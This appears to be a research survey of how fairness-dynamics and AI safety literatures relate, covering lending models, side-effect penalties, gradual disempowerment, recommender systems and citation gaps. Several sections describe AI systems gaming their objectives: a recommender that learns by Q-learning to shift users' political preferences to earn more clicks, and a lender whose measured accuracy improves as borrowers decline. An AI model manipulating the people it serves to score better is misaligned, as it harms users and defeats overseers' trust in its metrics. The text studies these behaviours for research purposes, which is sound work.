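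Liu and colleagues tested their model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repayment, but not when it lost ten times as much. A bank with the higher loss breaks even only at a 91% chance of repayment, so it lends less to everyone, and matching lending rates across groups requires fewer risky loans. Equal opportunity did not lower the average score in either case.

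A more direct rule has been proposed, under which the bank raises the disadvantaged group's average score as far as it can within a fixed limit on lost profit. In the example, the first group does best when the bank lends to everyone with a score above two thirds, which would cost the bank 44% of its profit from that group. The rule works only if someone can predict how loans change people's scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a related learning algorithm, which keeps the probability of returning a classifier with unfair long-term effects below a limit that the user chooses.

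### Lending over many rounds

Liu and colleagues studied only one round of lending, partly because other economic changes might matter more than lending over longer periods. D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds in 2020. Their equal-opportunity bank lent more to the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank did, but the gap in credit scores grew wider. Whether this left the group better off depends on if one measures the loans it received or its credit scores.

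Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym* that a bank can meet the equal opportunity test every year and still fail it overall. Suppose it approves 50% of good borrowers in each group in the first year and 90% in the second. One group has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 300 in the second, while the other has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the bank approves 80% of the first group's good borrowers and only 60% of the second's.

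One response is to apply the fairness condition to the whole sequence of decisions. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced return parity for this purpose and proved that in some cases no policy can equalise two groups' expected rewards. In its example, one group starts in a state that gives a reward at every step, the other starts in a state that gives none, and no action moves anyone between the two. If the reward is 10 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, the gap is 100 under every policy.

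When parity is possible, their theorem bounds the gap by how much the groups differ in their rewards, in the policies applied to them, and in how often their members occupy each state. If the groups share one reward function and one policy, only the difference in state occupancy remains. Their algorithm is therefore designed to make the groups spend similar amounts of time in similar states. In tests on two recommendation datasets, it reduced the gap while maintaining the recommender's performance.

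Chi and colleagues suggest using users' satisfaction as the reward for a recommender, but for predictive policing they suggest the share of predicted crimes that officers find. Equal shares in two districts would mean that the forecasts were equally accurate, but would reveal little about how patrols affect residents. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) instead compares the rewards of the people being judged, so in its lending example both groups must receive loans equally often. The outcome curve shows that equally frequent loans can still leave one group worse off.

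### When a fairer policy also serves the lender

The lender can gain from fairness too under the conditions that Valdrighi and colleagues derived. Accepting an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing. If that person repays, their score rises and they return as a better customer. A test on old data includes the small cost but not this later gain.

The effect on the lender depends on how fairness is defined. One definition improves the position of the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate. A small move toward it helps the lender whenever repayment raises scores and refusals cost the lender nothing. The other definition aims for equality and may also tighten the standard for the advantaged group, which can lose the lender good customers. In an experiment with American credit data, the loss from turning away good customers outweighed the gain,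 and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

With the first version, the researchers varied the reward for repayment while a default always cost 150 points and a refusal 50. They gave fairness a weight between 0, where only the lender's loss matters, and 1, where only fairness does:

| Points gained by repaying | Weights that a fairer policy beats | Bar for Black applicants at that limit |
|---|---|---|
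| 37.5 | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | about 550 |

The lender's preferred cutoff for Black applicants was about 655, and the cutoff for white applicants did not change. In each case, a bank that gave fairness less than the listed weight could have chosen a fairer policy and been at least as well off after one round.

A lender can also gain by harming borrowers. Suppose a bank judges itself by how often it classifies people correctly, including those it refuses. It will be wrong half the time about an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying. If it lends to them and they default, their chance of repaying next time might fall to 10%, and the bank can then refuse them and be wrong only 10% of the time. If repaying leaves their chance at 50%, the loan cuts the expected future error rate from 50% to 30%. Valdrighi and colleagues saw this effect in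 a simulation where scores could only fall, with the bank's accuracy improving as Black applicants became less likely to repay.

Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of incentive, where a system scores better by making people easier to predict. Valdrighi and colleagues derive it for policies chosen in advance and do not ask whether a learning system would discover it. They cite the founding paper on performative prediction but no AI safety work.

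### The social burden of a higher bar

In the models above, people do not respond strategically to the bank's rule. When people do respond strategically, the rule imposes costs before anyone receives a loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures these costs by a rule's social burden, the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted. This average includes qualified people who decide that the cost is too high. The difference between two groups' burdens is the social gap.

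Take the bank from the gaming example, where everyone who scores 0.6 or above is qualified, and suppose there are two groups of equal size that differ only in what their members pay to raise their scores. Members of group A still pay 5 per unit, so they can afford to gain 0.2. Members of group B pay 10 per unit and can afford to gain only 0.1.

| | Bar at 0.6 | Bar at 0.7 | Bar at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
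| Unqualified members of A accepted | 20% of A | 10% of A | none |
| Unqualified members of B accepted | 10% of B | none | none |
| Qualified members of B rejected | none | none | 10% of B |
| Social burden on A | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Social burden on B | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

With a bar of 0.8, the bank rejects members of group B who start between 0.6 and 0.7, a quarter of the qualified people in that group. With a bar of 0.7, it makes the same number of mistakes by lending to unqualified members of group A, so it has no reason to prefer either bar on accuracy. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a repayment would choose 0.8, which shifts the harm from its mistakes onto qualified people in group B and quadruples the burden on both groups.

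Milli and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off. Once borrowers game their scores, any bar that makes the bank more accurate than the bar that was best before gaming must also increase the social burden, and under mild conditions it widens the social gap too. In the same American credit data that Liu and colleagues used, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher bar widens the gap even if raising a score by a point is equally hard for both groups.

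They suggest that institutions should often set a bar between the two extremes, or raise it gradually while people learn how to game it. They also mention concurrent work in which paying for the disadvantaged group's preparation can leave everyone worse off. Their model treats every change in a score as gaming. If people became better able to repay by working for a higher score, some of the burden might be worth bearing.

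### Penalties for side effects

The corresponding problem in AI safety is how to stop a system from doing damage that its objective does not cover. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues give a system its usual reward minus a penalty for losing the ability to reach states it could have reached by doing nothing. A robot that breaks a vase can never again reach a state where the vase is whole, so it incurs the penalty even if its designers left vases out of the reward. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, instead penalises changes in how well the system could achieve a set of other goals.

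Neither method uses the fairness models, and neither compares losses between groups. Suppose a bank's decisions leave ten people permanently unable to borrow. A penalty that adds up lost possibilities is the same whether all ten belong to one group or five belong to each of two groups, but a fairness researcher would treat these as very different results. The social gap or return parity could be added to the penalty as a second term to make this comparison.

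Side-effect penalties also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, which for a bank means refusing everyone, refusals would carry no penalty, even though people who can't borrow can't build a record of repayment. Liu and colleagues' main model simplifies in a similar way by assuming that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. Valdrighi and colleagues allow for a refusal to lower the score, which is more useful for designing side-effect penalties. Combined with a baseline of each person's position before the decision, their version would count refusals as a harm.

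*Be Considerate* (2021), by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, comes closer to the concerns of fairness research by adding to a system's reward an estimate of how its actions affect other agents' prospects. Adding a condition on differences between groups to such an objective would require little new mathematics. Software would not be an obstacle either, since Srinivasan's lending simulation runs on OpenAI's Gym, a standard interface for training reinforcement learning systems, and its profit-seeking bank is named the "max reward agent".

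### Slow loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a more recent safety paper by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. Each replacement may make sense for whoever makes it, but losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep it in others.

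Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Many of these harms are familiar topics in AI ethics. Kasirzadeh has also written on algorithmic fairness. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024), which studies how policies change inequality over time, cites Kasirzadeh's 2022 work on structural injustice.

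Both papers make verbal rather than mathematical arguments, and neither builds on a model of delayed impact. The outcome curve could make part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument more precise. Liu and colleagues' bank does no active harm because it stops lending before its loans start to hurt borrowers on average. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes institutions that lose this restraint because they keep profiting after the people affected have begun to lose. A model would have to specify the institution's break-even point, the public's break-even point, and what moves them apart. Each of these could be measured in at least some industries.

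Newer fairness simulations could help with other parts of these arguments. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, models applicants who leave a lending system after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. This withdrawal would matter for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because people who stop taking part in an institution have less influence over it. *MAFE* (2025) simulates environments where unfairness arises from several decision-makers acting together, which is closer to the accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes than a model of a single bank is.

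### Group-level harm and unequal burdens

Safety researchers had some good reasons to leave out groups. Extinction would harm everyone, and measuring who suffers more adds little to the case for preventing it. The early work on side effects used small grid worlds with vases and boxes, with no groups to compare. Krakovna and colleagues' paper appeared only three months after Liu and colleagues', so it is understandable that it didn't use the earlier work. The lending models hold the institution fixed, whereas gradual disempowerment is about institutions that change.

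These reasons are weaker for slow risks. If people lose influence over decades, some will lose it first, probably those whose work is easiest to replace and who have the least savings or political power. The rest may see little reason to object until their own position has weakened. Average human influence could stay high meanwhile, just as a lender's overall accuracy can be high even though it rejects qualified people in group B. Measuring each group separately might therefore give an earlier warning, although nobody appears to have tested this.

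Unequal burdens also matter for ordinary safety measures. Suppose an AI company answers advanced biology questions only for people who can prove that they work at a recognised laboratory. A stricter check would keep out more impostors, but it would also be harder for honest researchers at small or poorly funded institutions to pass. Milli and colleagues' framework fits this case almost unchanged, with the company in place of the bank.

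### Learned incentives and irreversible outcomes

Fairness researchers had reasonable grounds for leaving out learned incentives in 2018. The bank in Liu and colleagues' model picks a threshold by solving an equation, so it cannot discover an unexpected strategy, and the institution in Milli and colleagues' model is just as simple. Neither paper cites AI safety work, but most of the closely relevant work did not exist yet. The omission is harder to defend in 2026, when Valdrighi and colleagues describe a lender whose measured performance improves as its borrowers decline. They could take from safety research a name for this problem and a way to test for it, which is to train learning systems in the simulation and see whether they exploit it.

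Irreversible outcomes are a harder case. A model in which scores move up and down describes lending fairly well, because a damaged credit score usually recovers and a regulator can order a bank to change its rule. It describes prison sentences, evictions or the removal of children from their families less well, because a later correction does not undo what happened. Chi and colleagues' impossibility example already contains a state that nobody can leave. They treat it as a starting condition that makes parity unattainable, while Krakovna and colleagues' penalty is meant to stop a system from putting anyone in such a state.

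## Recommender systems and the researchers who work on both sides

Recommender systems choose the posts, videos and products that people see online. They interest fairness dynamics researchers because they change their users over time, and safety researchers because developers can train them to pursue long-term goals. Work on recommenders has produced some of the clearest contact between the two fields. Safety ideas reached fairness researchers through this work, but fairness dynamics had less influence on the safety papers, even those by researchers who had worked on both subjects.

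### User tampering

A recommender trained to collect clicks over a long period can get more of them by changing what its users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their argument starts with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A causal model of recommendation therefore needs a variable for preferences that the system cannot observe.

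Once the model includes that variable, it contains a path from the system's action to its reward:

recommendation → user's preferences → later clicks → reward

A system that can change preferences through this path, and earns more by doing so, has an incentive to change them. Designers can't easily remove either of the first two arrows, because what people read affects their interests, and a recommender that learns from clicks needs those clicks to reflect what people like.

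Suppose someone clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing posts, and each right-wing post they see makes them 10% more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a limit of 75%. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click will always show left-wing posts and get an average of 12 clicks from 30 posts. A system that plans ahead can show seven right-wing posts first, which raises the chance of a click on a left-wing post to 75%, then show 23 left-wing posts and average about 18 clicks.

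Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a similar case in a simulation with five types of user, three news sources and 30 recommendations per user. They trained the recommender by Q-learning. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their views, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the rest showing them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, since it could not polarise them. It used the same strategy on types of user that were not included in its training.

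Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation and chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy. The result therefore shows that a system can discover tampering from clicks alone, but it is not evidence that real platforms do. They also report that a simpler policy earned similar rewards without exploiting tampering. That policy recommends at random for ten rounds and then sticks with the most successful source. About three of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so it also polarises people, though by accident. This does not count as exploitation under their definition, which requires that the system would have learned to act differently if it had no influence on preferences. A fairness researcher would be more interested in the effect on the user, which could be much the same under either policy.

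Safety researchers had suggested treating manipulation of users as reward tampering, where a system interferes with its own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, because the user is part of the system's environment and the reward function still counts clicks correctly. Most proposed solutions to reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on what the system observes next, which is false for a user's preferences. One remaining solution is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. But if someone became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, a system relying on an outdated model would keep showing them too little political content.

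Gohar and colleagues' warning about user tampering applies directly to methods they review, several of which maximise long-term engagement while giving different groups of items a fair share of exposure. In the example above, the tampering system gives right-wing posts 23% of its recommendations, so it would satisfy a rule that required at least 20% for each side.

### Measuring and penalising changes in preferences

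In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose checking a recommender's influence on people's preferences before deployment. They train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose, so that it learns how preferences change. The network can then simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a new recommender.

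It is hard to decide which changes in a user's preferences are bad. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they consider fairly safe, so that they don't have to define a good change: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. They call the second "natural" preference shifts. A recommender does well if the items a user chooses would also have suited these preferences.

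For example, a model can represent preferences and items as directions, with engagement equal to the cosine of the angle between them. If a recommender moves someone's preferences from 130° to 270° and then shows an item at 270°, engagement is 1, the maximum. The same item scores −0.77 under the person's initial preferences. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of the scores from current, initial and "natural" preferences, so it gains much less from this kind of change.

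In a simulation with ten rounds of recommendations, the average totals were:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term system had the highest engagement, but its users ended up with items they would not originally have wanted. The penalty largely fixed this, which is unsurprising because the training objective included the same scores as the test. It also cut the long-term system's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-term system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

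These systems trained directly on the simulated users, which a real company could not safely do with its customers. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model to train and evaluate the systems instead, the penalised system still scored higher than the ordinary long-term one. But the model overestimated the ordinary system's three scores, which added up to 7.17 in its estimate and 3.36 in reality. An auditor could use the method to compare two recommenders, but its estimate of how much harm either does may be unreliable.

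An earlier workshop paper, *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2020), by Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, describes how engineers at companies had adjusted recommenders to serve values such as diversity, fairness and well-being. The engineers usually addressed one problem at a time, by training a classifier on examples that people had labelled, and seldom involved users. Stray and colleagues look to alignment research for ways to learn values from the people affected. They treat fairness as part of alignment, as one of the values a recommender should serve, but do not use the mathematics of fairness dynamics.

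### Recommenders as control systems

Control theory offers a third approach. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat users, creators and the recommender as three connected systems. In their simplest model, a user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation r moves it a little:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αrₜ

The recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.94 and 0.06 after 20 rounds. As in the urn model of policing, a fixed rule with no planning is enough to cause the harm.

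Researchers disagree about how common planning recommenders are. In 2023, a group of mostly safety researchers wrote that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. De Pasquale and colleagues describe such methods as largely experimental and not yet widely used. Both statements could be true if a few large platforms use these methods for parts of their service. If De Pasquale and colleagues are right, user tampering is for now a smaller problem than the ordinary feedback loop.

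A second model simulates which users stay on a platform. Two groups start at 49.5% and 50.5% of users. In each round, 40% of the first group and 50% of the second receive a recommendation, and everyone else leaves. New users join in proportion to the current mix. On average, the first group's share falls to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty. Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender also changed its own audience, but De Pasquale and colleagues do not cite that work.

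The third model adds creators, who tend to leave if fewer than about 10% of users see their work. Two groups of 100 users each prefer a mainstream creator, and ten other users prefer a niche one. If everyone sees their favourite, the niche creator reaches under 5% of users and probably leaves, and the best match for those ten users drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Raising the niche creator's share to 10% would reduce the immediate value to users by about 3%. Guaranteeing the same share to a third creator, whom nobody much likes, would reduce it by another 10%. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore suggest that a guarantee based on how many users would value a creator's work can be better than equal exposure, although a platform might still want to protect an unpopular creator who represents a missing viewpoint.

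### Does opposing content help or harm?

De Pasquale and colleagues propose reducing polarisation by mixing in more varied content. In their model, if a fifth of recommendations are random, the two users above settle at around 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. But Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that seeing the other side's posts makes people more extreme, so in their model more varied content would increase polarisation. They base this assumption on a 2018 field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues.

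Neither paper cites the other, so neither addresses the contradiction. Carroll and colleagues' method could help, since it learns how people respond from data instead of assuming it. But its "natural" reference point comes from random recommendations, which would polarise people if Kasirzadeh and Evans are right. Researchers would need to establish how people respond to opposing content before treating variety or randomness as safe. The gap between the two literatures matters in practice because a designer who read only one of them could choose a remedy that makes the problem worse.

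### Bringing agents to FAccT

The 2023 statement about deployed recommenders comes from a paper that brought AI agents to fairness researchers' best-known conference. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more it has these characteristics:

- Underspecification: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
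- Directness of impact: it affects the world without a human stepping in.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time.

By this standard, a system that writes a literature review given only a topic is more agentic than a search engine. The bank's approval rule in the lending example has a direct impact and a measurable objective, but it shows little of the other two characteristics.

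Some critics object that calling software an agent lets its makers avoid blame. Chan and colleagues reply that people remain responsible for the systems they delegate to, much as employers can be liable for negligent hiring. They argue that denying software any agency would be riskier, because people might not notice when they were giving up control. They also warn that if separate groups each hand over decisions for good reasons, people may collectively lose power. David Krueger, one of the paper's senior authors, later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which develops a similar argument at length.

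Chan and colleagues cite both fields in their discussion of delayed harms. They cite Liu and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues on long-term fairness, and soon afterwards Krueger, Carroll, Kasirzadeh and their co-authors on recommenders that manipulate users. Two of Chan's co-authors, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, had earlier written the 2020 paper on auto-induced distributional shift with one other researcher, and that paper cited none of the landmark work on fairness dynamics. The change suggests that some safety researchers had begun to read this work, or had found co-authors who did. But the fairness papers appear only in a list of earlier studies, and Chan and colleagues do not use their models.

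Alan Chan returned to FAccT in 2024 with *Visibility into AI Agents*, which proposes identifiers, monitoring and activity logs for agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which studies developers who use software agents, also cites the 2023 paper. Both later papers are about supervising agents, a more familiar safety topic than how agents change a population.

### What the recommender papers cite

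The two lists of landmark works from the earlier citation count give a rough comparison:

| Paper | Year published | Fairness dynamics landmarks | AI safety landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 2022 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | 2023 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2023 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| De Pasquale and colleagues | 2026 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Only Chan and colleagues cite landmarks from both lists, but all four papers cite *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2019 AIES paper by Ray Jiang and colleagues. Researchers on both sides therefore share some reading on feedback loops in recommenders that is not reflected in the landmark count. They differ in whether they go on to study the system's incentives or the loop's effects on groups.

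### Bridge authors

Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan worked together on *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* and on robots that interpret people's instructions. Carroll and colleagues, who include Dragan, thank Milli for discussions but do not cite the social cost paper. They had little reason to, because that paper is about people who game a rule, not people whose preferences change. Their omission of performative prediction is more surprising, since a recommender that changes its users also changes its own data. However, the original performative prediction framework leaves out lasting changes in people, which are Carroll and colleagues' main subject.

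Milli, Carroll and Dragan later worked together on an audit of Twitter, first released in 2023. They and their co-authors asked users about posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and posts in chronological order. The algorithm amplified angry and divisive political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Researchers in both fields had studied this concern in simulations, and the audit added evidence from a working platform.

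Dylan Hadfield-Menell came to recommender systems mainly from alignment. He co-wrote the papers with Stray and Carroll, as well as the earlier work on objectives that leave something out. In 2019, he and Gillian Hadfield published a paper at AIES that compared alignment with incomplete contracts, which cannot specify what to do in every situation. He thus took safety ideas to an ethics conference, but the recommender paper with Carroll shows no sign of borrowing from fairness dynamics.

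Atoosa Kasirzadeh has written on structural injustice, existential risk and the divide between safety and ethics. The user tampering paper lists both "AI Safety" and "AI Ethics" among its keywords, and its formal tools come from safety research. Gohar and colleagues cite it, which shows that the idea reached fairness researchers. The user tampering paper cites work on treating users and producers fairly in recommendations, but none of the landmark papers on fairness dynamics.

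Alan Chan's work is the clearest example of ideas moving in both directions. His 2022 paper on scoring rules combined performative prediction with the safety literature on oracles in a model that depends on both. His 2023 paper reached a wider audience but combined the fields less closely.

Sarah Dean came from the fairness side, where she co-wrote *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. She also co-wrote *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes documenting what a system appears to optimise. Chan and colleagues recommend this proposal as a way to reduce unintended harm. Although Dean has worked on both subjects, her 2026 control paper with De Pasquale and Frasca cites no safety research on recommenders.

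### Was sharing a university enough?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, pursued both lines of work. The founding paper on performative prediction came from Berkeley, Dean earned her doctorate there, and Carroll, Dragan and Stuart Russell were there when they wrote about preference shifts. If working at the same university were enough to close the citation gap, the paper on preference shifts should have cited research on fairness dynamics.

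Berkeley made some joint work possible. Milli, Dragan and Moritz Hardt wrote together about social costs, and Alexander Pan's paper on feedback loops in language models had co-authors from both communities. Working on the same problem gave them a reason to use each other's ideas. Yet the recommender paper with the most balanced reference list of the four came from a group based mainly in Montreal and Cambridge. Only one of the paper's 22 authors, Micah Carroll, was at Berkeley.

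## Why the communities grew apart

Fairness dynamics researchers and safety researchers have often worked at the same universities and published at the same conferences, so distance does not explain why they cite each other so little. The two groups may study different things, belong to different institutions, disagree about which harms matter most, or simply read within their own specialities. All four explanations could be partly true, but they would produce different citation patterns. The disagreement about harms is the best-known explanation, but it fits the gap around fairness dynamics worst. Ordinary specialisation fits best, and the safety community's habit of publishing outside conferences probably widened the gap.

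### Decisions about people and agents with goals

Fairness researchers mostly study decisions about people, while safety researchers study systems that pursue goals. If this difference caused the gap, the two groups should cite each other often when their subjects overlap and rarely otherwise.

The two fields mostly study different subjects. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of 3,550 papers, one of the two researchers assigned each paper up to three risk categories based on its title and abstract. Ethics papers were almost alone in discussing how people can challenge automated decisions and how software manages workers, while collusion between AI systems and outside tampering with a system's rewards came up almost only in safety papers. Even when both groups study data that change over time, safety researchers mostly ask whether the system still performs well, and ethics researchers tend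 to ask whether it is still fair.

The two communities also study systems that differ in complexity. Much of the theory in fairness dynamics concerns a threshold on a single score, such as a credit score, and a researcher who worries about highly capable agents might not expect a theorem about such thresholds to be useful.

But citations are also missing where both communities study the same subject, as in the early work on self-fulfilling forecasts. Differences in subject could still explain the gap indirectly, because researchers who start from different subjects develop different vocabularies and then search for papers using their own terms.

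Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, describe another difference, between studying a system and studying the organisation around it. They matched three of the five problems in the 2016 safety agenda with real failures:

- **Uber:** In 2018, a test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was distracted by a phone. This looks like a failure to plan for an absent supervisor. But managers could have reviewed how operators behaved and rarely did, and the official investigation blamed the company's safety culture.
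- **Tesla:** In a fatal crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car, as safety researchers recommend, but had relied too heavily on the automation to react.
- **IBM Watson:** A Houston cancer centre invested $62 million in a tool that learned from guidelines and journals because privacy law kept it from using patient records. When a drug trial with only four lung cancer patients led doctors to revise their guidelines, the tool's advice did not change.

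Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers pay too much attention to what developers control, such as the reward function, and too little to users, institutions and affected communities. The same criticism applies to most fairness dynamics papers. A lending model, for example, represents the bank as an equation and leaves out the managers and staff who might ignore a safety procedure. In this respect, fairness dynamics is closer to AI safety than to much of AI ethics.

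The criticism did reach safety researchers, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite it in their 2025 safety review. Dobbe returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report. But Raji and Dobbe's own paper cites none of the six landmark works on fairness dynamics, although its newest references date from 2020 and at least four of the six had appeared by then. Critics of AI safety can therefore overlook fairness dynamics as easily as safety researchers do.

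### Forums, laboratories and funding

Fairness dynamics papers appear mainly in conference proceedings, while many safety papers appear on forums or company websites. If this explains the gap, safety researchers should find fairness papers more easily than fairness researchers find safety papers.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, examined how the safety community produces and spreads ideas. They analysed the community's forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions, and argue that these activities reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company and continues to read safety papers on the forums after work. Nothing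 on this path would introduce the student to research on delayed impact.

The study shows how a person could become a safety researcher without encountering fairness research. It does not show that the safety community is more closed than others, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore AI ethics or other parallel communities in depth. They published it in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that criticized the AI industry. According to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's introduction argued that a few powerful industrialists constrain the content of mainstream computer science publications.

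Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a December 2025 report by Celia Ford, gives safety researchers' reasons for avoiding academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months. In 2023, David Krueger listed three reasons he had heard from safety researchers outside universities: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. A former OpenAI employee described a different obstacle, a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications.

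Academics also contributed to the isolation. Krueger told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Safety researchers who expected that reaction had less reason to write for an academic audience.

Funding may also keep the groups apart by paying for separate training programmes and research organisations. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, which is a reason for caution about its coverage, although here it criticises a circle of donors that includes Coefficient Giving. This does not show that funding reduces citations, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the role of funding open.

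The citation record partly supports the institutional explanation. Fairness researchers cited the work on user tampering and Hudson's scoring rules after both had appeared at conferences. Safety researchers who write about forecasting cite work on performative prediction more often than performative prediction researchers cite them, as expected under this explanation.

This explanation accounts less well for what safety researchers missed, such as the four landmark papers on fairness dynamics that were already available to Krueger and colleagues in 2020. Forums also do not always slow the exchange of ideas. The post on self-fulfilling forecasts gained its missing references within about two months, sooner than a conference would have published it.

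Roytburg and Miller conclude from their co-authorship study that the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the divide persists even though the fields share many themes. But they did not measure funding, departments or career paths, and earlier in the paper they attribute the divide to two intellectual disputes. Either explanation could account for their finding that most collaborations stay within one field.

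### The distraction argument

The better known of those disputes is over whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. It predates most research on fairness dynamics. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, describing superintelligence as at worst a distraction from AI's real problems.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects. The second is that these effects distract people from addressing the harm that AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues dispute each effect:

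| Claimed effect of discussing existential risk | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives were already powerful, and many academics and civil society figures also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. |
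| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator unacceptable. |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. |

They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum. Concern about extinction can lead people to consider many other risks, and rules for present systems may reduce future dangers. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone concerned with present harm might prioritize removing biased and toxic text from training data, but this might do little to prevent an AI takeover.

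The replies are strongest on legislation, where they cite specific laws. On investment and the influence of executives, they mainly offer a more plausible cause, which does not show that talk of extinction had no effect. Much of their evidence that present harms have kept their share of attention comes from one 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

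Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants five headlines about AI catastrophe and a control group none. The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

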